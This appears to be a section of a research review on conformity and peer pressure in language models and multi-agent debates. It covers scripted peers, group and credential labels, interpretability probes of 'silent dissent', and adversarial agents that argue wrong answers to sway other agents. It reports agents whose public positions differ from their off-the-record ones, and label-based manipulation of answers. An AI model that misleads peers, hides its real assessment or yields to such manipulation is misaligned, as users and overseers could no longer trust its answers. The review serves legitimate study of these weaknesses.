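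Size looks more important in another experiment with scripted peers. In *LLMs Trust Their Own*, Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026) tested 12 open-weight models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families, with 3 to 72 billion parameters. The nine tasks ranged from a text version of Asch's line test, drawn with equals signs, to school science and logic puzzles. Seven peers each gave only the letter of an answer. When all seven gave the same wrong answer, the models gave up an average of 13.3 per cent of their correct answers. On the eight tasks for which the researchers also varied the number of allies, the rate was 27.8 per cent for the two smallest models, 10.4 per cent for the six with 7 to 14 billion parameters, and 7.1 per cent for the four with 27 billion or more.

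The conflict is smaller than these averages suggest. With only 12 models, the correlation between size and conformity (−0.47) was not statistically significant. Seven of the 12 are also smaller than any model in Hussain and Nielbo's pool, so size may matter mainly below about 14 billion parameters. In Soffer and colleagues' three families, larger models were almost always more accurate (a correlation of 0.95), so the effects of size and ability are hard to separate. Hussain and Nielbo's pool separates them better because it mixes developers and years. Two of its models have 35 billion parameters, but Cohere's Command R, from 2024, gave up 56.9 per cent of its correct MMLU answers, while Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, from 2026, gave up 3.4 per cent. Ability therefore seems to protect a model, and size helps to the extent that larger models are more able.

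Even a capable model yields on questions near the limit of its ability. Bellina and colleagues made their colour task harder in ten steps by bringing the two colours closer together. Qwen2.5 32B conformed more as the task got harder (a rank correlation of 0.97), even though it had answered every image correctly when alone. Larger models conformed less on easy images but remained vulnerable on hard ones.

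The evidence is mixed on whether confidence also protects an answer. In a 2024 study of four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, Zhu and colleagues found that the models had been less confident on the questions where they later conformed than on those where they never did. Bellina and colleagues found no consistent relationship between confidence and conformity once they accounted for difficulty. This may be because they measured confidence by the raw score the model gives to the correct option, whereas a model's probabilities depend on the differences between the scores of its options. Hu and Qu measured the probabilities themselves in small open models. Even when a model had given its correct answer a probability above 0.99, lines of text that stated a wrong answer without naming any speaker overturned it in 52 to 70 per cent of cases.

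Conformity can disappear on very easy tasks, unless the prompt reveals what the experiment is about. In *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, Bose (2026) gave three open-weight models a text version of Asch's line-length task, in which five scripted peers all answered wrongly. When the prompt presented it as a routine task, every model conformed in less than 1 per cent of trials. When the prompt named the Asch experiment, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B conformed in 83.3 per cent of trials, while the two Llama models stayed near zero. In some replies, gpt-oss-120B stated the correct length and then followed the group. It conformed in only 39.2 per cent of trials when Bose replaced the lines with strings of invented symbols.

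Language models are trained on many descriptions of Asch's experiment and its result, so a model that recognises the set-up may reproduce the behaviour described. This could affect other studies, since Zhu and colleagues tell the model that it is a participant in an experiment, and Soffer and colleagues mention a study in their prompt. Hussain and Nielbo mention neither, yet their models conformed more, so such hints can't explain the effect in general. Bose did not test whether hints vaguer than the name have any influence.

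### The value of one ally

A single partner who gave the correct answer cut the errors of Asch's subjects by three quarters. Hussain and Nielbo found a smaller benefit among language-model agents. When one of an agent's four peers was correct, conformity fell from 22.8 to 15.3 per cent on MMLU and from 71.0 to 54.9 per cent on SimpleQA.

In this comparison, replacing a wrong peer with an ally both breaks the group's unanimity and adds a peer who states the correct answer. Hussain and Nielbo's study has another condition that helps to separate these effects, in which the fourth peer gave a different wrong answer from the other three. The models kept only 1.5 points more of their correct MMLU answers than they did against a unanimous group, a difference that could be due to chance. The ally therefore seems to help by stating the correct answer rather than by breaking the unanimity. However,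 Asch's subjects did benefit from a dissenter who was also wrong, and so did two of Zhu and colleagues' four models, Llama 3 and Gemma 2.

Soffer and colleagues varied the number of allies among their seven peers.

| Allies among seven peers | Two models, 3–4 billion | Six models, 7–14 billion | Four models, 27–72 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 27.8% | 10.4% | 7.1% |
| 1 | 29.2% | 13.5% | 6.0% |
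| 2 | 25.2% | 11.5% | 4.3% |
| 3 | 15.2% | 6.0% | 1.3% |
| 4 | 3.5% | 2.9% | 0.3% |

The large models yielded less with each additional ally, while the smaller ones barely changed, or yielded more, until the wrong answer had nearly lost its majority. One ally made no significant difference on average across all 12 models, and five models conformed more with an ally than without. The largest increase was 9.6 points, in Qwen2.5-7B.

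The two studies seem to disagree about the value of one ally, but one ally is a quarter of a group of four peers and only a seventh of a group of seven. Two allies among seven is closer to one among four, and with two the rate for the large models had fallen by 39 per cent, similar to the 33 per cent in Hussain and Nielbo's MMLU results. The remaining disagreement concerns models smaller than Hussain and Nielbo's, and these do appear to respond to the number of votes on each side. In the visual tests, Qwen2.5 32B likewise conformed much less when a fifth of the participants were correct, and hardly at all when half were.

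Reasoning before answering changed the smaller models most. When Soffer and colleagues asked their models to explain their reasoning first, average conformity fell from 13.3 to 6.7 per cent, and no model's rate rose by more than 1.2 points when it had an ally. With reasoning, the two smallest models yielded gradually less as they gained allies, instead of changing abruptly near the majority.

### Who the peers are

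People conform more to their own group. Soffer and colleagues cite a 1990 experiment by Dominic Abrams and others, in which errors rose from 32 to 58 per cent when the wrong majority belonged to the subject's own group and fell to 8 per cent when it belonged to another. Soffer and colleagues tested this in language models by putting a group label next to each peer's answer and telling the model in the prompt which group it was in. One pair of groups was simply Blue and Green.

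| Seven wrong peers | From the model's own group | From the other group |
|---|---|---|
| Blue or Green | 16.4% | 4.2% |
| AI assistants or humans | 17.4% | 11.8% |
| The model's own family or GPT models | 16.4% | 6.9% |

Without labels, the conformity rate was 13.3 per cent. Labels generally reduced conformity to outsiders more than they increased conformity to the model's own group, and meaningless colour labels had the largest effect. Peers labelled as human were the exception, since the models followed them about as often as unlabelled peers. Soffer and colleagues suggest that training may teach models to defer to humans, or that the models may already assume unlabelled study participants are human.

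The labels also determined whether an ally helped. Averaged over the three pairs of groups, conformity to a wrong majority from the model's own group rose from 16.7 to 21.4 per cent when one peer from the other group gave the correct answer. So if six AI assistants are wrong, one human who gives the correct answer can make the model more likely to side with the assistants. When the wrong majority came from the other group, an ally from the model's own group reduced conformity from 7.6 to 5.2 per cent. Most of these effects were no longer statistically significant when the models reasoned first.

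Labels that suggest reliability had more influence. When the prompt described the wrong peers as "safety-aligned" or "safety-audited" and gave the model no such status, conformity was 19.6 per cent, compared with 6.2 per cent when the peers lacked the credential. The highest rate, 35.8 per cent, came when the model and the wrong majority held the credential and the only correct peer did not. Nothing in the prompt supported the credential, so anyone who can write the labels could change the model's answers without giving it any evidence.

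Bellina and colleagues found similar effects in their visual tests. Conformity rose by about 15 per cent on average when the wrong answers supposedly came from scientists, judges or policemen, and it fell when they came from children. It also rose when the model and the sources shared an arbitrary group such as "Group X". But their models discounted answers from "chatbots", whereas Soffer and colleagues' models followed AI assistants most readily. This is probably because Soffer and colleagues' prompt described the other assistants as AI "like you", while the prompt in the visual tests gave the model no identity it shared with the chatbots.

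Bellina and colleagues also looked for normative influence, which Deutsch and Gerard described as the wish to meet others' expectations. They told the model either that other participants would see its answer or that they would not, using 100 differently worded pairs of sentences. Most of the 12 models conformed more when the answer was supposedly public. The sentences contain no information about colours, so uncertainty about the right answer can't explain the difference. The models may have learned from human writing that people agree more in public, which would produce the same result without any concern for approval.

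### Certainty and reasons

A confident tone increased conformity in one experiment and reduced it in another. In the first, Zhu and colleagues had scripted peers give the same wrong answer in different wordings. Everyday phrases such as "I think it is Kings" produced more conformity than the bare answer, and confident ones such as "I am sure it is Kings" produced still more. Uncertain phrases reduced conformity in Llama 3 and Gemma 2 but increased it in Mistral and Qwen2.

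Hussain and Nielbo found that wrong peers were less persuasive when they expressed certainty. When each peer was "absolutely certain", conformity fell by 4.2 points on MMLU, 6.6 on GPQA and 12.7 on SimpleQA. On each benchmark, it fell in at least 21 of the 23 models. The researchers suggest that the models treat asserted confidence as a reason for suspicion.

Their models were larger than Zhu and colleagues' and mostly newer, which may explain the reversal. The wording may also matter. Zhu and colleagues varied their confident phrases from one participant to the next, which sounds more natural than four assistants all declaring themselves absolutely certain. Neither team tried the other's phrases, so it is unclear which difference is responsible. The later result deserves more weight because it comes from many more models, but it covers only one emphatic sentence, not confidence in general.

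Adding a short reason had little effect. When the peers in Hussain and Nielbo's study added that their answer "aligns with the standard interpretation", conformity rose by 2.1 points on MMLU and by only 0.1 on GPQA. On MMLU, it rose in just 14 of the 23 models. The sentence could accompany any answer, so the result is weak evidence of how models respond to a real argument.

### Repetition

When several peers agree, the prompt repeats the same words, and this repetition may influence a model even if it does not treat the peers as separate sources. Zhu and colleagues tested whether a long list of participants alone could mislead Llama-3-8B. Accuracy fell sharply when all the participants gave the same wrong answer, but adding participants had little effect when each gave a randomly chosen wrong answer.

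In Hu and Qu's tests without named speakers, one repeated wrong answer changed the model's answer in 91.6 per cent of cases, compared with 51.3 per cent for one named speaker. Developers therefore can't assume that an agent has weighed independent opinions when it accepts an answer that appears several times in its prompt, since some of those appearances may be copies of the same text.

### Peers with a history

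Agents that work together over time can also see how their peers answered earlier questions. Weng, Chen and Wang (2025), in *Do as We Do, Not as You Think*, studied this with BenchForm, a benchmark of 3,299 reasoning questions. They tested 11 models from 2023 and 2024 under five protocols, four of which add six scripted peers.

| Protocol | Peers in earlier rounds | Peers in the final round |
|---|---|---|
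| Raw | none | none |
| Correct Guidance | none | all correct |
| Wrong Guidance | none | all wrong |
| Trust | all correct | all wrong |
| Doubt | all wrong | all correct |

Nobody tells the model which earlier answers were right, so it has to judge its peers' record. Weng and colleagues count the questions the model answered correctly under Raw but incorrectly under Wrong Guidance, Trust or Doubt. They call the result a conformity rate, though strictly it measures harmful changes in the model's answers.

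| Model | Wrong Guidance | Trust | Doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma2-27B | 39.7% | 28.4% | 66.1% |
| Llama3-70B | 14.7% | 44.4% | 69.9% |
| Qwen2-72B | 28.9% | 30.5% | 30.0% |
| GPT-4o | 24.4% | 37.9% | 26.6% |
| Llama3.1-405B | 10.0% | 15.3% | 43.2% |
| Average | 23.5% | 31.3% | 47.2% |

Wrong peers were more persuasive on average when they had answered correctly in earlier rounds, but this did not hold for every model. Llama3-70B gave up its correct answers three times as often, while Gemma2-27B gave them up less often. Much of the effect in Llama3-70B appeared after a single round of correct peers, when it gave up 33.9 per cent of its correct answers, compared with 44.4 per cent after five rounds.

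The Doubt figures measure how often a model abandons a correct answer that all six peers share in the final round, which is quite different from conformity. Weng and colleagues conclude that models learn to distrust their peers more readily than to trust them. But a low Doubt rate can also be a sign of credulity. Qwen2-7B had a rate of only 27.5 per cent, but it gave up 95.3 per cent of its correct answers under Wrong Guidance, so it probably did well under Doubt because it followed whatever its peers said last. BenchForm also has no protocol in which the peers are right throughout, so it is hard to tell how many of the Doubt errors come from distrust and how many from the long, mostly wrong conversation before the question.

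The benchmark contains another example of an ally that did not help. When one of the six peers in the Trust protocol gave the correct answer in the final round, Qwen2-72B's conformity rate rose from about 30 to 39.9 per cent. The model may have had reason to discount that ally, because it had been wrong in the earlier rounds, when the other five were right.

Peers can also build rapport with a model by agreeing with it. Song, Pala and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Can't Handle Peer Pressure*, simulated this in a quiz called KAIROS. They first recorded a model's own answer to each question and estimated its confidence by running it repeatedly with parts of its network randomly switched off. They then showed the model a history of earlier rounds in which its peers had agreed with it 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100 per cent of the time, a percentage they called the trust level. Unlike the history in BenchForm,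 it reflects agreement with the model, whether or not the model was right.

On the current question, the peers either repeat the model's answer or oppose it. To oppose a correct answer, they choose the wrong option that is either most or least plausible to the model. The results for Qwen2.5-14B show the effect of rapport.

| Qwen2.5-14B | Peers had never agreed with it | Peers had always agreed with it |
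|---|---|---|
| Kept a correct answer that peers repeated | 95.4% | 99.2% |
| Kept a correct answer against the most plausible wrong one | 67.5% | 54.0% |
| Kept a correct answer against the least plausible wrong one | 73.6% | 51.2% |
| Replaced a wrong answer with the peers' correct one | 67.1% | 72.5% |

Rapport made the model easier to mislead and slightly easier to correct. Its average confidence was about the same at every trust level, which suggests that rapport changed how much weight the model gave its peers' answers rather than how sure it was of its own. Across the five models that Song and colleagues tested, average confidence was 0.88 on correct answers that a model kept and 0.58 on wrong answers that it corrected. These figures compare correct first answers with wrong ones, so they do not show whether confidence helps a model keep a correct answer.

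Rapport also removed the advantage that models normally have in resisting implausible answers. Qwen2.5-14B resisted the least plausible wrong option better than the most plausible one when its peers had never agreed with it, but slightly worse when they always had. The frontier models that rejected implausible words in Rajasekaran and Vasileiou's experiment had no history with their peers. Rapport might make them less selective too, but the KAIROS results come from models of at most 14 billion parameters, and no comparable test exists for the frontier models of late 2026.

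## What an agent that gave in still represents internally

The experiments so far mostly record the answer an agent states, but Asch's interviews showed that people who state the majority's answer do not always believe it. Social psychologists call it private acceptance when a person believes the majority's answer, and public compliance when the person goes along without believing it. If some agents in a debate only comply, the final agreement overstates how many of them would give that answer alone. Researchers have looked for compliance in language models by asking agents again in private and by examining a model's internal activity as it answers.

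### Asking agents in private

In *Conformity, Confabulation, and Impersonation*, Baltaji, Hemmatian and Varshney (2024) gave GPT-3.5-Turbo agents different nationalities and had them discuss survey questions about international relations in groups of five. Each agent answered privately before and after the discussion. In debates, agents that started as the only dissenter kept their private answer in 46.5 per cent of cases. Those that kept it still said something different during the debate 43 per cent of the time on average, which looks like compliance. The other lone dissenters changed their private answer, about half of them to the group's, which looks more like acceptance. Some of these changes were probably noise, since 15.6 per cent of all private opinions after a debate matched neither the agent's first opinion nor anything said in the debate.

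Later studies found more compliance, but they also wrote social pressure into the prompt. YS (2026), in *Everyone Conforms, No One Believes*, reports that 64 to 94 per cent of dissenting agents, depending on the model, publicly went along with a norm they privately opposed. The prompt had told them that they opposed the norm and wanted to fit in. Ghaffarizadeh, Izadkhah and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Agents Say When No One Is Watching*, paired agents in roles such as senior and junior researcher, and gave one of them a reason to stay on good terms with the other. Across ten models, that agent's public position differed from its off-the-record one in roughly 40 per cent of turns, compared with about 3 per cent when it had no such reason. The rate was above 90 per cent for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 9.3 per cent for Claude Opus 4.6. The researchers treat the off-the-record replies only as what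 the agents write for a different audience, not as their real beliefs.

Agents can also accept a false answer privately without endorsing it publicly. In *Believed but Not Said*, Huang, Zou and colleagues (2026) had ten agents chat about a factual question while three of them kept asserting the same false answer. The other seven gave that answer privately in 51.6 per cent of the turns after they had seen it, but endorsed it publicly in only 19.7 per cent. When asked for their own view, rather than for an answer based on the discussion, they kept 86.4 per cent of their false answers. Huang and colleagues argue that the gap is not explained by agents being free to state no answer in an open chat. Agents that privately held the true answer rejected the false one in 61.9 per cent of their turns, while those that privately held the false answer endorsed it in only 34.3 per cent.

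An agent's private answer also depends on how researchers ask for it. Mansuri, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent discussion gains less when dissent is withheld*, found that when agents gave their public and private answers in a single reply, the private one tended not to have moved to the majority yet. It had moved more often when researchers asked for it in a separate call. The same agent could therefore count as complying under one method and as accepting under the other. In a follow-up test that used separate calls, GPT-4o mini's public and private answers differed, while those of the other three models, including Gemini 3.8 Flash, matched.

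### A question with an unstated step

In *Silent Dissent*, Ni and Zou (2026) first tried to find the agent's own answer, a multiple-choice letter, in the model's internal activity at the moment it replied. To check the method, they had a coordinator tell agents which letter to report regardless of their own answer. The agent's own letter should still have been detectable, but it ranked first in none of 1,000 cases. They therefore looked for a premise behind the answer instead.

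Each question takes two steps to answer. To name the capital of the country where the Sagrada Família is located, an agent has to work out that the church is in Spain and then recall that Spain's capital is Madrid. Spain is the "bridge" between the steps, and nobody in the conversation mentions it. The agent first answers alone. Three scripted peers then all say Rome, and a moderator asks the agent to answer again. The researchers read the agent's internal activity just as the new answer begins. If the agent says Rome while Spain is still detectable in that activity, they call it a silent dissenter.

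The researchers kept only facts for which the model could complete both steps separately as well as the whole sentence. This left 3 to 9 per cent of the original 45,595 facts, depending on the model. They also dropped every question that the agent got wrong when it first answered alone.

To detect the bridge, Ni and Zou used two tools that translate a model's activity into words. At each position in the text, a language model holds a long list of numbers, the vector h, which each of its layers updates in turn. After the last layer, a fixed matrix W turns h into a score for each token the model could write next. One of the tools, the logit lens, applies W to h from an earlier layer, skipping the remaining layers. This often fails because earlier layers may encode the same word differently than the last layer does.

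The Jacobian lens, which Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) introduced in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, corrects for the difference. For each layer, they measured how small changes in the activity h affect the final vector at the same position and at later ones, then averaged the effects over a thousand texts to get a matrix J. The logit lens scores tokens by W · norm(h), where norm is a rescaling step, and the Jacobian lens scores them by W · norm(J · h). The highest-scoring tokens are the words that h would make the model more likely to say, now or later, in an average context.

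In an example from Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), Claude completes a sentence about the number of legs on the animal that spins webs. The lens shows "spider", although the word appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. Replacing the "spider" pattern with the one for "ant" changes Claude's answer from 8 to 6, so the lens can pick up steps that a model actually uses. It covers only single-token concepts, so Ni and Zou searched for the first token of each main word in a name.

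They checked whether the bridge was among the 100 highest-scoring tokens, out of at least 128,000, in each of a set of layers chosen beforehand. They did the same for a control entity, the bridge of an unrelated question, which appears nowhere in the conversation. The bridge score is the bridge's rate of reaching the top 100 minus the control's. A score of 0.85 means Spain's rate was 85 percentage points higher than the control's, and a score of zero means the two rates were equal.

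| | Qwen3.5-4B | Qwen3.6-27B | Gemma-4-E4B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gave in to three wrong peers | 8% | 39% | 25% | 90% |
| Bridge score when peers agreed with the agent | 0.63 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.52 |
| Bridge score in agents that gave in | 0.85 | 0.22 | 0.24 | 0.03 |
| The same agents, read with the logit lens | 0.06 | 0.00 | 0.05 | 0.00 |
| Gave in when their first answer was hidden | 89% | 73% | 36% | 71% |
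| Bridge score in those agents | 0.43 | 0.29 | 0.37 | 0.25 |

In three of the four models, agents that stated the peers' answer still represented their original bridge. Qwen3.5-4B's score of 0.85 comes from only 54 agents, and it exceeds the score with agreeing peers because the model happened to give in on questions whose bridge was easy to detect. When the questions are held fixed, giving in lowered the score in every model, slightly in Qwen3.5-4B and almost to nothing in Llama.

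The scores are not comparable enough across models to show that models that yield less retain more of the premise. Ni and Zou fixed the layers before testing each model, but they had to change the selection rule between models. In Qwen3.6-27B they read layers 52 to 55, where the score is 0.22. Their earlier rule would have selected layer 62, where it is 0.73. The scores also depend on the cut-off. If the bridge has to reach the top 10, the score falls to 0.12 in Qwen3.5-4B and to zero in the other three models. The advantage of the Jacobian lens depends on the cut-off too. When Ni and Zou compared ranks directly, it disappeared in Qwen3.6-27B and reversed slightly in Gemma.

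The Sagrada Família example is also not typical of the cases where agents gave in. In three of the models, no agent gave in on a question about a capital city, and in Qwen3.6-27B only 14 did. The results come mainly from questions about the country where a person was born or a university is located.

Agents that gave in also represented a bridge leading to the peers' answer, such as Italy when the peers answered Rome. The scores were 0.40 and 0.16 in the two Qwen models and 0.21 in Gemma. The agents may simply associate the bridge with the answer. An answer such as "France" fits many birthplaces, so an agent cannot infer from it which city the peers had in mind, and Ni and Zou do not claim that it does.

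### Hiding the agent's first answer

In the main test, the agent's earlier answer, Madrid, was still in its context. That word alone might have made the bridge, Spain, detectable even if the agent had stopped working on the question. Ni and Zou therefore replaced the first answer with "(answer submitted)" and repeated the test. The bridge was still detectable in all four models, including Llama, where the score rose from 0.03 to 0.25. It was also detectable in agents that had not answered before seeing their peers' responses. A model can therefore work out the bridge from the question while stating the majority's answer.

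Hiding a model's earlier answer had a much larger effect on how often Qwen3.5-4B gave in, which rose from 8 to 89 per cent. Two of the other models also gave in more often, while Llama did so less. Kumaran and colleagues had also found that Gemma 3 changed its choice more often when that choice was hidden from it. The low conformity of Qwen3.5-4B in the main test therefore depended heavily on one line of the prompt. A developer who leaves agents' earlier answers out of a debate may get very different behaviour from the same model.

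### From a represented premise to a belief

Agents that gave in and still had a clear bridge score were probably working on the question rather than only repeating what they had read. A model might represent Spain just because it has read a question about the Sagrada Família, but one of Ni and Zou's controls makes this explanation less likely. When a coordinator told agents what to state regardless of their own view, the bridge scores were 0.25 in Qwen3.5-4B and at most 0.04 in the other models, compared with 0.48 to 0.79 when agents answered alone. Reading the question was evidently not enough to produce the higher scores.

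The same control shows that a low score like Llama's 0.03 is not evidence that the agents had come to believe their peers, because an agent that is told what to say may never work out the bridge.

Even a high score does not show that an agent privately believes the answer is Madrid. It could work out that the country is Spain and still say Rome because the prompt just repeated Rome three times. Hu and Qu found that repeated text can overturn answers even when it is not attributed to a speaker, and in that case the agent would not be hiding a view from anyone. Ni and Zou therefore use "dissent" to mean a represented premise, not a belief.

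The researchers also tested whether the premise could still lead to the original answer. In agents that had given in, they added the Jacobian-lens direction for the original bridge to the vector at the point where the answer begins. In Qwen3.5-4B, the original answer then became the most likely one in 41 per cent of cases, compared with 8 per cent when they added the direction for an unrelated bridge. In Qwen3.6-27B, the figures were 19 and 9 per cent, a difference that could be due to chance. Adding the bridge direction had no effect in Gemma or Llama, although adding the direction for the original answer itself worked in all four models. The researchers chose the intervention strength that worked best after seeing the results.

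Ni and Zou think the Qwen results resemble public compliance without private acceptance. That reading seems too strong to me. When the model answers Madrid after an experimenter strengthens its representation of Spain, this shows that it can still get from Spain to Madrid, not that it was withholding the answer. A more direct test would be to remove any remaining trace of Spain and check whether the agent becomes harder to bring back to Madrid. The failure in Gemma is equally inconclusive, because a single intervention at one position may miss how that model uses the bridge entity.

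Kumarappan and Mujoo (2026), in *Not Just RLHF*, copied activity from runs without peer disagreement into runs with it, and traced the loss of correct answers to a narrow band of middle layers. Their interventions suggest that pressure suppresses the features behind normal reasoning rather than activating a separate sycophancy circuit. This account is less reassuring than the previous one, but the two are compatible, because a premise can become weaker and remain detectable. The weakening may not be specific to giving in, though. In Qwen3.6-27B and Llama, a peer who merely mentioned another bridge lowered the score about as much, even though the agent kept its answer.

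All of this evidence comes from models with at most 27 billion parameters, tested on facts they knew well. Agents yield most on questions they are unsure about, where they may not represent a correct premise internally.

### The same readout in live debate

Ni and Zou also let three copies of each model debate freely for three rounds. On facts the models knew, agents rarely switched from a correct answer to a peer's wrong one. Only Llama produced enough of these cases to analyse, and it produced just 29. The agents that switched had a bridge score of 0.20, about the same as agents that had kept their answer against a wrong peer. So the premise can survive in live debate too, at least in Llama.

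Ni and Zou tested whether counting what agents represent internally works better than counting what they say, since agents that give in may still represent the premise of a correct answer. They gave each agent a "latent vote" for the candidate answer that ranked highest in its internal activity. After one round of debate, latent votes were no more accurate than stated votes in any model. In Qwen3.5-4B, latent votes were right 71 per cent of the time, compared with 76 per cent for stated votes.

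Latent votes were more accurate than stated votes only in the later rounds of Qwen3.6-27B's debates. The stated votes' accuracy fell from 78 to 30 per cent and then recovered to 44, while the latent votes' accuracy stayed between 66 and 69. Conformity did not cause the fall. Of the 648 agents that were right in round 1, only 2 adopted an answer that a peer had given in that round, while 414 switched to one that no peer had given. Ni and Zou could not explain these switches.

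## How a persuasive agent moves a group

Most of the scripted peers described so far gave only an answer, sometimes with a stock phrase, so their influence depended mainly on how many of them agreed. Agents in a live debate also argue, and one with a convincing argument might persuade a group that outnumbers it. To measure the argument's effect, an experimenter has to change what the peers write while keeping their number fixed.

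### One adversary among three agents

*MultiAgent Collaboration Attack* (Amayuelas, Yang and colleagues, 2024) reports an early test of debates in which one agent argues for a wrong answer. In each debate, three agents running the same model answered a question about general knowledge, common misconceptions, medicine or law. One agent, the adversary, received a wrong answer and defended it in every round, while the other two tried to answer correctly. The agents answered alone in the first round and debated for two more, and then a majority vote decided the group's answer.

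To assess the adversary's effect, the researchers measured how the accuracy of the majority vote and agreement with the adversary changed between the first round and the last. Agreement is the share of the other agents that give the adversary's answer. A fall in accuracy alone doesn't show that the adversary persuaded them, because agents may abandon a correct answer for a wrong one that the adversary never proposed. If accuracy falls while agreement rises, the adversary has probably persuaded them. The table gives both changes in percentage points, averaged over the four sets of questions.

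| Model | Change in group accuracy | Change in agreement with the adversary |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | −24.4 | +35.6 |
| Llama 3 8B | −18.8 | +39.2 |
| Qwen 1.5 14B | −13.4 | +23.5 |
| Yi 1.5 9B | −11.2 | +19.0 |
| GPT-4o | 0 | −7.8 |

The adversary succeeded against every model except GPT-4o. GPT-4o's accuracy fell by 6 points on the general-knowledge questions, but agreement with the adversary also fell, by 10 points, so the other agents were not adopting the adversary's answer. The adversary and its targets always ran the same model, so it is unclear whether GPT-4o resisted persuasion well or argued badly.

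Amayuelas and colleagues also compared these debates with debates that had no adversary, and found accuracy lower by 10 to almost 40 per cent. This comparison overstates persuasion, because an adversary replaces an honest vote with a wrong one even if it convinces nobody. Suppose each honest agent is right 70 per cent of the time, independently of the others. Three honest agents produce a correct majority 78 per cent of the time. If an adversary replaces one of them, the other two must both be right, which happens 49 per cent of the time. Copies of one model share many mistakes, so the actual loss from the adversary's vote is probably smaller. The changes in the table largely avoid this problem, because the adversary votes in both the first and last rounds.

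Larger groups were more accurate overall, but their accuracy on the misconception questions still fell from round to round by about the same proportion. Extending debates to as many as nine rounds did not help either, because agents that had switched to the wrong answer tended to keep it.

Kraidia, Qaddara and colleagues (2026), in *When collaboration fails*, report that a single coherent and confident adversary lowers a group's accuracy by 10 to 40 per cent and raises consensus on wrong answers by more than 30 per cent. They too find that extra agents or rounds do not reliably protect the group. The accuracy range and the conclusions are so close to the 2024 results that it is safer not to count the paper as an independent replication.

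A single adversary's success seems to depend heavily on the setting. *Adversarial robustness of LLM-based multi-agent systems for engineering problems* pairs a team leader with an advisor that gives misleading advice. Whether the leader accepts the wrong solution depends on the wording of its instructions, the task, the number and order of the agents, and even their names.

### One agent that decides for the group

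An adversary has to win over several agents in a vote, but only one if a single agent makes the decision, as when an assistant consults other agents before answering a user. *Social Dynamics as Critical Vulnerabilities that Undermine Objective Decision-Making in LLM Collectives* (Ko, Shin and colleagues, 2026) tested this second arrangement. A representative agent reads five peers' answers and reasons, then gives the final answer. Some peers are adversaries that all argue for the same wrong option, while the rest try to answer correctly.

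Ko and colleagues first varied the number of adversaries. All six agents ran the same model, and each peer could give only a one-sentence reason. The table shows the representative's accuracy on MMLU-Pro, averaged over the benchmark's 14 subjects.

| Adversaries among five peers | Qwen2.5 7B | Qwen2.5 14B | Gemma 3 12B | GPT-4o mini | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Haiku |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 39.1% | 46.6% | 41.6% | 46.4% | 60.7% | 57.9% |
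| 2 | 36.4% | 45.2% | 37.2% | 44.3% | 56.8% | 53.9% |
| 3 | 29.9% | 31.3% | 23.1% | 38.6% | 48.8% | 39.4% |
| 5 | 22.1% | 10.0% | 0.5% | 15.1% | 25.2% | 19.5% |

Two adversaries lowered the representative's accuracy by about 3 points on average, and a third, which gave them a majority, lowered it by another 10. The representatives still kept between 55 and 83 per cent of their original accuracy, so they were not simply counting votes. A majority vote over the peers would have got every question wrong once three of them backed the same wrong option.

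The effect also appeared in a reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before it answers. When OpenAI's o4-mini was the representative and GPT-4o played the adversaries, accuracy on one set of questions about race fell from 98.6 per cent with two adversaries to 66.8 with three and 27.8 with five.

Those questions come from BBQ, a benchmark of short stories that tests for social bias. Some stories contain the facts needed to answer, while in others the facts are missing and the correct answer is "unknown". On the gender questions, two adversaries barely affected Qwen2.5 14B when the facts were missing (99.0 per cent correct), but lowered its accuracy from 83.4 to 65.1 per cent when the story contained them. With five adversaries, accuracy was 7.4 per cent when the facts were missing and 19.7 per cent when the story contained them. Clear evidence in the question therefore helped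 the agent slightly against a unanimous group but not against a minority.

In one of the stories with a clear answer, a witness describes how a man threw a bottle at a bartender who would not serve him. Three of five peers argued that nobody could tell who had started the fight. Qwen2.5 14B agreed, and when Ko and colleagues asked it why, its explanation began with "The majority of the responses". A model's stated reasons may not be what produced its answer, but these at least fit the pattern in the accuracy figures.

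The prompt may explain part of this deference. The representative is prompted to choose an answer "based on the responses generated by other agents" and instructed to integrate all the agents' perspectives into one conclusion, so an agent that follows five agreeing peers is partly doing as instructed. The representative also doesn't answer alone first in the same trial, so the experiment measures lost accuracy rather than how often the representative abandons a correct answer.

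Varying the number of adversaries does not isolate the effect of their number either, because each additional adversary replaces a peer that was trying to answer correctly and brings another argument as well as another vote. The other experiments by Ko and colleagues keep the number of adversaries fixed and change the arguments. The table compares the effects in percentage points of accuracy, with Qwen2.5 14B as the representative. In MetaTool, the benchmark in the last two columns, the agent must decide whether a request needs an outside tool and, if so, which one.

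| Change in the peers | BBQ | MMLU-Pro | Is a tool needed? | Which tool? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From no adversaries to three | −24.2 | −15.3 | −48.1 | −10.6 |
| Three adversaries, from Qwen2.5 7B to 14B | −9.5 | −6.1 | −30.3 | −7.3 |
| One adversary, from one sentence to three paragraphs | −5.0 | −0.7 | −2.5 | −1.1 |

More capable adversaries lowered the representative's accuracy more, although the prompt didn't reveal which model had written each message. The quality of their arguments mattered more when there were more adversaries, at least in one pair of models. With Qwen2.5 7B as the representative, replacing 7B adversaries with 14B ones lowered accuracy on MMLU-Pro by 1.2 points when there was one adversary, 3.4 when there were two and 7.4 when there were three.

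More capable adversaries were sometimes less persuasive. GPT-4o is more capable than Qwen2.5 14B, yet three GPT-4o adversaries left the 7B representative with 25.2 per cent accuracy on MMLU-Pro, compared with 22.6 per cent for three Qwen2.5 14B adversaries. Ko and colleagues suggest that models find arguments from their own family more persuasive, perhaps because of a shared style. The experiment also does not rule out that GPT-4o argues less effectively for answers it would not give itself.

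When a single adversary wrote three paragraphs (about 250 words) instead of one sentence, the accuracy of Qwen2.5 14B fell by roughly 10 points on the BBQ stories that contained the answer. The longer text made almost no difference on the open stories and little on the other benchmarks. Qwen2.5 7B lost 3 to 4 points on every kind of BBQ story.

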